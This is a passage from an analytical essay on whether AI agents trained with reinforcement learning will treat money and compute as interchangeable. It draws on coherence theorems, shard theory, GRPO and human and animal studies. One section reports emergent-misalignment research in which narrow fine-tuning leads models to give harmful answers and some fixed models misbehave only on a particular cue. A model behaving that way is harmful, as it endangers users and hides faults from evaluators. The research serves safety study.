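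Settings can divide a resource into different goods, as the labels do for Mara's gift and wage dollars. If "compute while coding" and "compute while trading" are different goods, an agent can value the first much more than the second without being inconsistent. The coherence view then implies nothing about fungibility.

Avoiding this requires a reason to count them as one good. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Compute is a favourable case, because an agent that wants it only for what it can do with it, and can move it freely between jobs, has no reason to care which job an hour of it belongs to. But this depends on what the agent wants, which the four axioms don't determine.

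*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a different restriction, letting utility depend only on the final state. Under this restriction, the theorem excludes only policies whose inconsistencies connect every final state to every other. Such policies make sense only for an agent that doesn't care which final state it reaches. To get a contradiction from the GPU-hour trades, we had to bring back the assumption that the agent wants money, by adding that having an extra $3 is better than not having it.

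The result also depends on how the final state is described. If the description lists the agent's hours of compute for coding and for the shop separately, the agent can value the two differently even at the end. The proof implies a single valuation of compute only if the final state records just the total. It also requires the agent to know what state it is in, which real agents often don't.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect training to produce agents from this restricted class. The theorem helps to distinguish coherent agents from incoherent ones, but it doesn't predict which kind training will produce. According to the accompanying discussion, an incoherent system that looks like a utility maximiser at all must mostly be pursuing short-range objectives. An agent that saves compute only while coding would fit that description.

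Bales adds that we have to restrict the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities. An agent that sells its compute in the shop at a low price would be acting sensibly if it believed the compute was about to disappear. So we need to know a good deal about an agent's goals and beliefs before expected utility theory predicts anything about it, and Bales suggests that this knowledge might be more informative than the theory.

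### When a loss changes an agent

Even if we agree on how to describe the goods, and the agent does lose something it wants, it may have no clear reason to change by its own standards. If it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, its exchange rates imply that it is indifferent between $1 and $2. Repeating such trades can take it to almost any combination of apples and dollars, so it is implicitly indifferent between all of them. It then has no more reason to become consistent than to stay as it is. People with slightly inconsistent prices don't think like this, and they seem to become more consistent over time, but it is less clear that an unfamiliar kind of mind would do the same.

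Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nevertheless defends a modest version of the argument against Shah's criticism. On an AI Impacts page, Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different views. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its central business. The company wastes effort this way even if nobody exploits it.

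For a trained agent, what the training procedure rewards may matter more than the agent's own reasons. A loss of resources can shape the agent through training only if it happens during training and lowers the reward. If a coding task is scored only by how many tests the program passes, the agent can waste compute without losing reward. There is also pressure for the agent's valuations to converge across settings only if an outsider or the agent itself can trade between those settings. Separate budgets and scores remove that pressure by preventing such trades.

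Bales raises similar doubts about advanced AI in general. An agent loses nothing merely because it could be exploited. To exploit it, someone would have to know its preferences and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often do better by lying to the agent or by knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could have gone into, for example, making the agent better at finance, and choosing exactly as an expected utility maximiser would is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes between very many possible situations.

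Bales also points out that successful institutions often have inconsistent preferences. On a company board with three directors, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, even if each director's are transitive. Many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because exploitation is rare or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

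*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* offers a partial reply, because its losses come from the agent's ordinary choices and don't require an exploiter. Bales allows for such losses but thinks they justify only limited immunity. On this view, pressure to avoid them should make advanced AI more consistent than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it is likely to meet. Because developers currently optimise their systems in a training environment, Bales expects those systems to come closest to maximising expected utility in similar environments. On both this account and the rival view, an agent that is consistent in settings like those of its training may be much less consistent elsewhere.

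### What remains for money and compute

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that comes close to the question. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step an agent decides how much of its resources to use in each one. It saves whatever it doesn't spend, and its spending may bring in new resources. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its utilities from all the regions. It is willing to drain resources from a region it doesn't care about, and it prefers to take them from any region if it expects to gain more by using them elsewhere. If the regions are a coding task and a shop, this amounts to valuing resources fungibly. But the model assumes that the agent sums its utilities and can move resources between regions, and it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

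A developer can check several of these conditions for money and compute. Training records should show whether two jobs shared a budget, whether the agent could move funds between them, and whether its reward depended on the combined result. It is harder to find out whether the agent's goals extend beyond the current job. If they do, and the other conditions also hold, the coherence argument is stronger for money and compute than for pizza toppings, because the agent has a use for every dollar and wasting one in either job would have lowered its reward. Even then, the argument supports only roughly consistent prices. Small differences that barely lowered the reward could remain, and so could a range of prices within which the agent has no preference.

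If the conditions don't hold, the argument gives much less reason to expect fungibility. An agent could then value compute consistently across all its coding work and still place no value on it in the shop.

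## Why might training tie an agent's values to particular settings?

If training never makes an agent compare a GPU-hour in coding with a GPU-hour in a shop, something else must determine how much it cares about compute in each. According to shard theory, the agent will care about compute in situations like those where caring about it led to reward. CHAI credits the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then a postdoc there. They first developed it in 2022 as an account of human values, drawing on neuroscience theories of how the brain learns from prediction and reward.

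### From a sip of juice to a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice.

1. Juice gets into the baby's mouth, and inborn circuits respond to the sugar by releasing reward.
2. Credit assignment, the process that identifies which computations led to the reward, strengthens them. The next time the baby sees a pouch of juice, it is more likely to grab it and drink.
3. The baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, so it can know that there is a pouch behind it. One day it turns round, sees the pouch and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the drinking, which links the old reflex to the baby's knowledge of where things are.
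4. The baby starts to plan. Its juice-related computations now affect which plans it carries out, by making those that end in juice more likely. Pope and Turner call this bidding.

The result is a juice shard. It steers the baby towards juice rather than towards reward, and is active mainly in situations like those in which the baby has drunk juice before. Other shards form in the same way, perhaps one for playing with adults. A baby with both may turn to the juice, then to a friendly adult, then back to the juice. Learning tends to remove this dithering, because a baby that keeps turning back and forth gets neither. But the baby can stop dithering without having a fixed exchange rate between juice and play.

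Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to trade shares and rewards it for profit. When a trade makes a profit, the active computations might include comparing two prices, checking the cash balance and holding back when a fee would exceed the gain. Training strengthens all of these. The developer then gives the agent a programming job and a search tool that costs a dollar per query. The job has no share prices to compare and displays no cash balance. The dollars are worth as much as before, but little about the job resembles the situations in which the agent learned to be careful with them, so it may run a hundred queries when three would be enough.

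The agent might also be careful in both jobs, depending on which concepts were active when the reward arrived. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by Turner, suggests that learning builds on concepts an agent already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. A language model starts the trading task with a broad concept of money from pretraining. If that concept was active, training could make the model careful with money everywhere. If the model attended only to the number in the balance field, it may learn something much narrower.

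Different values can earn an agent the same reward in training. In Turner's example, an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, so training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. Similarly, in a trading task where dollars are the only resource, an agent that wants a higher balance can earn the same reward as one that wants resources of every kind.

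### What reward does to an agent

Turner's first claim about reward is that agents trained by reinforcement will not usually come to want reward itself above all else. When you go for pizza with friends after work, the first bite releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it: that seeing your friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that you should take out your wallet after ordering at a till. None of these thoughts is about reward. Turner thinks an agent would most directly become a reward-seeker if it were already making decisions for the sake of reward, because credit assignment could then strengthen thoughts about reward.

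The second claim matters more for exchange rates. Turner thinks that reward works by changing the network, and that the agent doesn't learn from it what anything is worth. If so, it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, as people often do when they assume that a job scored 2 is twice as good as a job scored 1. A developer then can't set an agent's exchange rate between two jobs just by choosing their scores.

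Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as a goal. But Turner concedes that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each task strengthens its own specialised skills, while both can strengthen any tendency to seek reward. The same reasoning seems to apply to compute, since a habit of saving it could earn reward in many kinds of task. Critics add that as the range of tasks grows, fewer accidental features accompany reward in all of them, so training should remove narrow substitutes for reward. Developers now train their models on a very wide range of tasks, which makes the narrowest shards less likely.

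### Stored values and planning

An agent's valuation of a resource can also go out of date. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, the agent stores an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from each state s onwards. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Each update moves the estimate towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count.

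Suppose an agent earns credits in one state and spends them at a shop in the next for a reward of 10. Let the learning rate α = ½ and the discount factor γ = 1. After long training, each state has a stored value of 10. The shop then stops accepting credits, so spending them brings no reward.

| Trips since the change | Stored value of earning credits | Stored value of spending them | Value of either to a planner that knows the rules |
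|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

After the first failed purchase, the agent still values earning credits as much as before, because it updates that estimate only when it returns to the state where it earns them. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can work out immediately that credits are useless, even just from reading a notice in the shop window. Psychologists test for the same difference in rats by making a food unappealing after the rats have learned to work for it.

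An agent may also never form stored values for situations it hasn't explored. Turner discusses value iteration, a method that repeatedly passes the value of distant rewards back to the states that lead to them. With enough repetition it finds the best policy, but such guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as having tried every action. An agent that has never tried saving compute in a shop has had no chance to learn that saving it is useful there.

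Most language models don't store a table of values. Turner's essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely the model is to take each action, but the resulting habits can go out of date too. If the developer stops updating the model's weights after release, experience alone won't correct them. A model that reasons before it acts, however, can notice that its credits have expired and stop collecting them. Critics of the essay point out that people make their important decisions by planning ahead, and these critics expect any very capable AI to do the same. The better an agent plans, the less its use of a resource should depend on where it learned to value that resource, provided its goals extend to the new setting.

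### What group-relative training can teach

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used policy-gradient method for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i earns reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

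Suppose four attempts at a small task earn 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If four attempts at a much bigger task earn 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, the mean and standard deviation are both 500, and the advantages are the same. Both tasks therefore give the model the same training signal.

The formula removes the unit and the zero point from each task's rewards. This loses nothing that matters within a task, since an expected utility maximiser makes the same choices if we multiply all its utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them. But rewards from different tasks can no longer be compared, because each task now has its own unit. This signal therefore provides no exchange rate between tasks that the model attempts separately. That conclusion is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

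How strongly training reinforces a success depends instead on how often the model succeeds. If one attempt in eight earns a reward and the rest earn nothing, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6. If four in eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. Training therefore reinforces a rare success at a trivial task more strongly than a common success at a valuable one.

Some current methods normalise rewards differently. Some subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, partly because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks. Others divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many tasks. The table shows the advantages of failures and successes if the batch contains only the two tasks above.

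| Method | Small task | Task with rewards 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by group standard deviation | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Subtract the mean only | −0.5 and 0.5 | −500 and 500 |
| Divide by batch standard deviation | −0.0014 and 0.0014 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know which version they use. Even the versions that preserve the scale may not teach the model to compare the tasks. The model learns the task with larger updates faster, and training may favour that task where the two need conflicting changes to the network. But the model never has to give up success at one task for success at the other.

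A model can learn an exchange rate when a single attempt involves two goods. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the developer deducts c points for every thousand tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One attempt is correct and uses 2,000 tokens, another is correct and uses 6,000, and a third is wrong and uses 1,000. If c is 0.01, the two correct answers have advantages of 0.75 and 0.66, so training favours them about equally. If c is 0.1, the advantages are 1.18 and 0.09, so training strongly favours the shorter one. Normalisation preserves the trade-off because it rescales points for correctness and points for tokens by the same factor.

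If the developer penalizes token use at the same rate in every task, the model may learn to value tokens consistently across tasks. A penalty applied only in coding tasks gives the model no incentive to save tokens in other tasks.

An agent can learn even finer comparisons from a shared budget. Suppose the earlier agent, which divides 100 GPU-hours between two settings, is rewarded for the total value it produces. If two attempts use the best split, worth 223.6, and two use a slightly worse one, worth 223.2, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if the worse split had produced nothing. GRPO could therefore remove small inconsistencies that barely affect the reward. In practice, results also vary randomly for many other reasons, and the formula magnifies that variation too.

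### How narrow training can spread

Scoring each job separately doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn separate values for each, because training on one job changes weights that the same network uses for others. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

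*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model trained on only 6,000 examples of code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so its spread depended on what the examples implied about why the code was written.

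Training on financial material can have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of author would write them, and this inference then affects everything it does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a "persona subspace", a set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking activity in those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding activity in those directions to a model with no fine-tuning produced misalignment of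 up to 45.4%. Removing the same directions from the weight updates left misalignment at 26.6%, which seems to count against the rival explanation that weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to alter other behaviour too.

The spread is also hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could partly predict how well aligned a fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be from the original model's internal activity on those questions. Where the training spreads therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

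Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on thirteen training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They say the reasons for the spread are still contested. They also note that some attempted fixes produce models that pass the usual tests but misbehave when a particular cue appears. So fine-tuning can produce both broad changes in behaviour and behaviour tied to particular settings.

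These experiments measured harmful answers rather than how models value resources, but they suggest that the spread of thrift may depend on what a model learns from its training examples. If it learns that it is a careful user of other people's money, it may be thrifty in the shop as well as in coding, but if it learns that coding tasks have strict budgets, the thrift may stay in coding.

### How separate values might merge

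Even if values start out tied to settings, they might not stay that way. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might similarly come to value gaining power over the world. Such an AI would have a reason to value compute in any setting where it could use it.

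Ngo describes a balance between simplicity and conservatism (keeping existing values). Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions that generalise well, which pushes values to merge. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights a little at a time, which helps to preserve existing values. People also simplify only some of their values, often trying to make their moral views consistent but rarely their tastes in food. Ngo expects that AIs may well systematise their values much less than people do, because larger networks have less need for simplicity.

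The essay also describes the opposite process, value concretisation. Suppose an AI has learned to value resources in general, and a developer then fine-tunes it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing only money now earns as much reward as valuing all resources. If valuing only money is also simpler, the AI may lose the broader value and stop caring about compute.

Ngo acknowledges that the theory is very speculative. One commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would replace them with a simpler value W, when it could use W as a shortcut and still check its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the original values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind will probably correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. The commenter's objection is weaker for resources, because an agent that wants compute only as a means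 can adopt a single valuation of it without giving up any of its final values.

Reflection could also tie an agent's values to particular settings. Suppose one shard leads an agent to seek dogs and another leads it to seek diamonds, and it keeps daydreaming about dogs when it should be working. It ends up with fewer of both than it would if it coordinated the two shards, so both give it reason to do so. Some shard theorists accept that many such agents will eventually behave like expected utility maximisers, but expect them to put most of their effort into becoming consistent in situations they expect to meet, because working out what to do in strange ones takes compute.

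The dog-and-diamond agent could keep both values and still come to treat resources consistently, as interchangeable. Caring for dogs and making diamonds both take energy. If an extra unit of energy would produce a lot for one purpose and little for the other, the agent can sometimes serve both better by moving energy to the first and some other resource to the second. Once no such trades remained, the exchange rate between energy and other resources would be the same for both purposes, just as two traders in a market face the same prices.

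Alternatively, one shard might take control by planning ahead and steering the agent away from situations that would activate its rivals. Someone who cares about being healthy may avoid the street with the sweet shop, so the craving for sweets rarely arises and reward no longer strengthens it. If the planning shard pursues its goal in every setting, it would value resources in every setting too.

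Critics doubt that anyone can predict which values will survive reflection. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill others face to face but could drop a bomb on a city. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide that their feelings about people nearby were exaggerated. An agent that saves compute in coding but wastes it in the shop could likewise start saving it in both or wasting it in both. It has a reason to save compute if it has goals that more compute would serve, but it may not if it merely has a habit of writing efficient code.

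### Criticisms of shard theory

Critics most often complain that shard theory is vague. It has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a trained network. It doesn't specify what a bid consists of, how much weight each bid gets or how the agent combines bids into a decision. A shard theorist could say that an agent's thrift shard was broad if the agent saves compute in the shop, and narrow if it wastes compute there.

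Defenders of shard theory reply that it does rule out some behavior, because a shard should be active only in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. For example, people have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The theory explains this by past reinforcement for deferring to people in authority, but it would be hard to reconcile with people becoming especially obedient around chihuahuas. An equivalent test for an AI agent would be to train it to save compute when coding, rank several new settings by their similarity to coding, and only then measure how much compute it saves in each. The ranking has to come first because almost any result could otherwise be made to fit the theory.

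Another criticism is that the theory skips the most important stage. It begins with simple reflexes, such as grabbing a pouch of juice, and ends with shards that plan and bargain with one another. Critics say this doesn't explain how reflexes turn into a rational agent and only moves that old puzzle inside the agent's head. Shard theorists concede that the gap is substantial. They have since turned to experiments, and cite a small maze-solving network as evidence that training can produce several goals, each active in different situations.

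Critics also argue that training for intelligence will produce values largely unrelated to the intended goal. In one proposal, a developer would train an AI to care about diamonds by having it complete increasingly difficult tasks and rewarding it near diamonds afterwards. Critics expect such an agent to value things that helped it with those tasks, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently, and to confuse diamonds with glittering objects or with being close to diamonds. The proposal's defenders agree that it might acquire these values but expect it to care about diamonds as well. If the critics are right about memory, hard and varied tasks could teach an agent to economise on some resources in general, even though it was rewarded only for the result of each task.

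## Do people and animals treat money and food as interchangeable?

Shard theory began as an account of human values, so people and animals are a natural place to test it. They are also a fair test of the coherence view, since a household can spend its income on almost anything and bears the cost of its own waste. If these conditions are enough to make an agent treat money as fungible, households should do so.

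### Money with labels

Many people sort their money into separate accounts, such as food, petrol and holidays, and judge a purchase against its account rather than against everything they own. Thaler called this mental accounting. He set out the idea in 1985 and developed it further in 1999. Much of the early evidence came from asking people about imaginary purchases, but economists have since tested the idea on real spending.

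Hastings and Shapiro (2013) studied petrol purchases in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*. American filling stations sell regular, midgrade and premium, and much of the more expensive petrol goes into cars that don't need it. If all three grades go up by $1 a gallon, the gaps between their prices stay the same, but a typical household has about $1,200 less to spend on other things. A household that treats money as fungible should react exactly as it would to losing $1,200 of income.

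Records of 10.5 million petrol purchases by 61,494 households show that they react far more to a rise in petrol prices than to an equal loss of income. A $1,000 loss of income makes a household less than a tenth of a percentage point more likely to buy regular, whereas a $1 rise in the petrol price makes it 1.4 points more likely. On the main estimate, the value of an extra dollar rises 15 times as much when petrol gets more expensive as when the household loses the same amount in some other way. According to Chicago Booth's *Gas pump riddle*, households that treated money as fungible would have reacted this way to the 2008 price spike only if it had cut their incomes by almost $100,000. When petrol prices fell later that year, households moved back up to better grades, even though the financial crisis was deepening and nearly every measure of consumer spending was falling sharply.

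The same households also bought milk and orange juice, where poorer families choose cheaper brands. Higher petrol prices had no clear effect on these choices, and the data ruled out an effect as large as the one on petrol choices. So the price rise seems to have made people more careful with money when they bought petrol, but not much more careful when they bought milk or juice.

That fits mental accounting, but other explanations are possible. In the best-fitting model, households try not to stray from their usual spending on petrol. Two other models, one based on loss aversion and the other on how much attention prices attract, fitted almost as well once Hastings and Shapiro relaxed some of the assumptions. The evidence that households violate fungibility is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

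SNAP, the main American food-aid programme, gives poor households a monthly amount that they can spend only on groceries. Most recipients already spend more than that on food, so the benefit frees up an equal amount of their own money to spend on anything. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, followed nearly half a million regular customers of a grocery chain for almost seven years. After joining the programme, households spent about $110 a month more on eligible food, or 50 to 60 cents of every benefit dollar. They spent at most 10 cents of each extra dollar of cash on food. The gap remained among households that had already been spending more than their benefits on food.

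These households also shopped less carefully, using fewer coupons or buying fewer of the shop's own cheap brands, but only for items that SNAP covers. In Thaler's consumer problem, this means the value of one more dollar had fallen only in the food account. The psychological pull needn't be strong to have this effect. In the model that Hastings and Shapiro fitted, a household would give up only 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid the discomfort of straying $100 from its default food spending, or about $17 for a family that consumes $2,000 a month.

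Earlier studies of food benefits disagree. One, on the original rollout of food stamps, estimated that 16 to 32 cents of each benefit dollar went to extra food, and found no clear difference from the effect of cash. Another found that Puerto Rico's switch from stamps to cash left food spending unchanged, though critics have questioned the study's validity. Estimates from recent decades are mostly higher, and Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* estimates about 50 cents for emergency benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic.

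In a more tightly controlled test, Abeler and Marklein had a German wine restaurant give its guests a surprise €8 voucher. On some days it was good for the whole bill, and on others only for drinks. Nearly everyone spends more than €8 on drinks there, so the restriction should hardly have mattered. But guests with a drinks voucher spent €18.94 each on drinks, compared with €15.04 for those with a general voucher. They drank about the same amount but chose more expensive bottles. With only 71 tables, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty, and in the published version Abeler and Marklein call the restaurant evidence suggestive.

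Their laboratory experiment is more convincing because it had a correct answer. Students bought two goods with known payoffs, first with 50 units of money and then with 50 plus a subsidy of 30. The best response was to increase spending on the subsidised good by only 3 units. Students who got the subsidy as cash increased their spending on that good by 28% of the subsidy. Students who had to spend the subsidy on that good could have moved their other money to compensate, but they increased their spending on it by 57% of the subsidy. One in five of this second group increased it by the full 30 units. A student who did this after choosing perfectly in the first round would earn 502 points instead of 561, about a tenth less. Students with good school grades in mathematics mostly ignored the subsidy's label.

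A deadline can have the same effect as a label. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five facts about MPCs*, gave French households €300 on prepaid cards. Households with a cash-like card spent 23% of the money within a month, and those whose balance expired after three weeks spent 61%. An expiry date is a good reason to use the card first but little reason to spend more overall, because a household can pay for its ordinary shopping with the card and leave its own money in the bank. Yet households in the study often paid by other means while the card still had enough on it.

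### Deciding one thing at a time

People can also waste money that carries no label at all. Narrow bracketing means making each decision as if it were the only one. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, gave people two choices on the same sheet and told them that the results would be added together:

- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

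Many people play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses, so they prefer A and D. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better whatever happens. With real money, 28% of participants chose A and D. When the experimenters instead listed the four possible combinations, nobody chose that pair. When the stakes were imaginary but a hundred times larger, the share choosing A and D rose from 28% to about 60%.

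The mistake comes from a change in how much the person will pay for safety. Define the risk premium of a gamble L as

π(L) = μ(L) − CE(L),

where μ(L) is its average payoff and CE(L) is the sure amount that the person finds equally good. B is worth £2.50 on average, so someone who prefers £2.40 for certain has a premium of more than 10p. D is simply B with £10 subtracted from each payoff. Someone who prefers it to a sure loss of £7.50, its average, has a premium below zero. This person buys safety where it costs 10p and refuses it where it is free.

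Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this holds in general. If adding a fixed sum to a gamble's payoffs changes a narrow bracketer's premium by more than some amount δ, that person will lose δ for certain in some pair of unrelated choices. The only expected utility maximisers who avoid this loss are those who are risk-neutral or have a utility function of the form α − β·exp(−rx), because their premium never changes. An agent with constant rates can therefore make decisions one at a time without such losses, but one whose rates vary has to consider its decisions together.

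Most people don't seem to. A statistical model fitted to a representative American survey and the laboratory data estimated that about 89% of people are narrow bracketers, meaning they make each decision in isolation. Education made no significant difference to how often people chose badly. The model makes the strong assumption that everyone has the same tastes. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested for bracketing more directly, with investment, sharing and shopping tasks. Between 40% and 43% of their subjects were consistent with narrow bracketing, and at most 16% with broad bracketing. After adjusting for how easily each model could fit by chance, they judged that narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects.

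### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Animal experiments let researchers control what an agent has learned, and when. In a devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the rat dislike the food, for instance by pairing it with poison, and returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Since the rat gets no new food to learn from, it will press less only if it connects the lever with food it no longer wants.

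C. D. Adams reported in 1982 that moderately trained rats pressed less for a devalued reward, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites a long series of replications. The heavily trained rat behaves like the agent whose stored value for its credits is out of date, while the moderately trained rat behaves like an agent that plans. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports a similar result in mice, where only the briefly trained animals pressed less for the devalued reward.

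More training doesn't always make behaviour more habitual. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had already drunk alcohol pressed less for more of it even after at least 100 training sessions. Some rats became more habitual over time and others less. Habits are even harder to demonstrate in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* discusses an experiment in which participants practised responding to signals and then had to change some of their responses. Those with four days of practice made more habitual errors than those with one session, but only when they had very little time to respond.

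According to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, habits also depend more on an animal's surroundings than goal-directed actions do, and a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make the animal attend to its goal again. This supports shard theory's claim that reward builds responses specific to particular settings. But it also suggests that an animal in a new setting may act on what it wants, instead of acting as if the resource had no value there.

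### Food that is worth more because of its history

A starling's preferences depend on how hungry it was when it learned about a food source. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, review experiments in which birds learned to peck at one signal when hungry and at another after a meal. Both signals produced the same food after the same 10-second wait. Given a choice, the birds preferred the signal they had learned when hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time. Their preference did depend on how much longer the experimenters made them wait for food from that signal. Fish, pigeons and grasshoppers behave similarly.

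In another experiment, it mattered which sources the birds had learned about in the same setting. They learned about A and B in one setting and C and D in another. Only one signal appeared at a time, so the birds had no practice in choosing. The experimenters then offered them new pairs.

| Choice | Wait for food | Rank in its training setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 10 s or 10 s | Worse or better | Preferred C |
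| A or C | 5 s or 10 s | Better or better | Preferred A |
| B or slower C | 10 s or 14 s | Worse or better | No preference |

In the last row, a good rank in training made up for a 40% longer wait. Birds that encountered the same two sources in a single setting preferred the faster one.

The birds' pecking shows that they remembered the waits correctly. A waiting starling pecks fastest around the moment when it expects food, and for both B and C the pecking peaked at 10 seconds. Yet the birds valued the two sources differently. If other kinds of agents learn this way, giving them accurate information about a resource won't be enough to make their valuations consistent.

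Cuttlefish can learn to prefer less food. They normally choose two shrimps over one. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, rewarded them six times for choosing one shrimp over none, and the animals then chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Others that had eaten the same food without making any choices still preferred two, so fullness wasn't the reason.

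Kacelnik and colleagues note that researchers have reproduced the effect of learning context in people. Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and their colleagues explain it by supposing that people rescale each reward x to the range of rewards on offer:

relative value = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min).

Suppose two options each pay either £10 or nothing, one with a 75% chance of paying and the other with a 25% chance. A second pair has the same chances but pays only £1. The four options are worth £7.50, £2.50, 75p and 25p on average. Rescaled within their pairs, they are worth 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Rescaling helps people learn the small-stakes pair as readily as the large one, and it does no harm as long as they only choose between options in the same pair. But if the experimenter offers the £2.50 option against the 75p option, someone who has stored only the relative values will choose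 the 75p option. People in these experiments often made this kind of mistake. Group-relative training also discards the scale of the rewards when it divides each task's rewards by their standard deviation.

### A common scale, and the effect of trading

Many biologists argue that animals must have a common currency, a single scale on which they can compare food, water, effort and risk. The starlings provide some support for this too. When a starling sees a single signal for food, it pecks sooner if the food is plentiful or arrives quickly. In a study of 15 pairs of options, a model based on these response times predicted the birds' choices better than any other model the experimenters tried. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013) combines the two findings by proposing that each option gets one overall value, which depends on the bird's state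 and surroundings when it learned about the option. A common scale therefore doesn't guarantee fungibility, because a starling can rank everything on one scale and still value equal amounts of food differently, as Mara does with her gift and wage dollars.

*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, while their preferences among items stayed much the same. The coherence view would predict this if animals choose more carefully when more is at stake, but consistent choices among foods in one laboratory don't show that animals choose consistently across settings.

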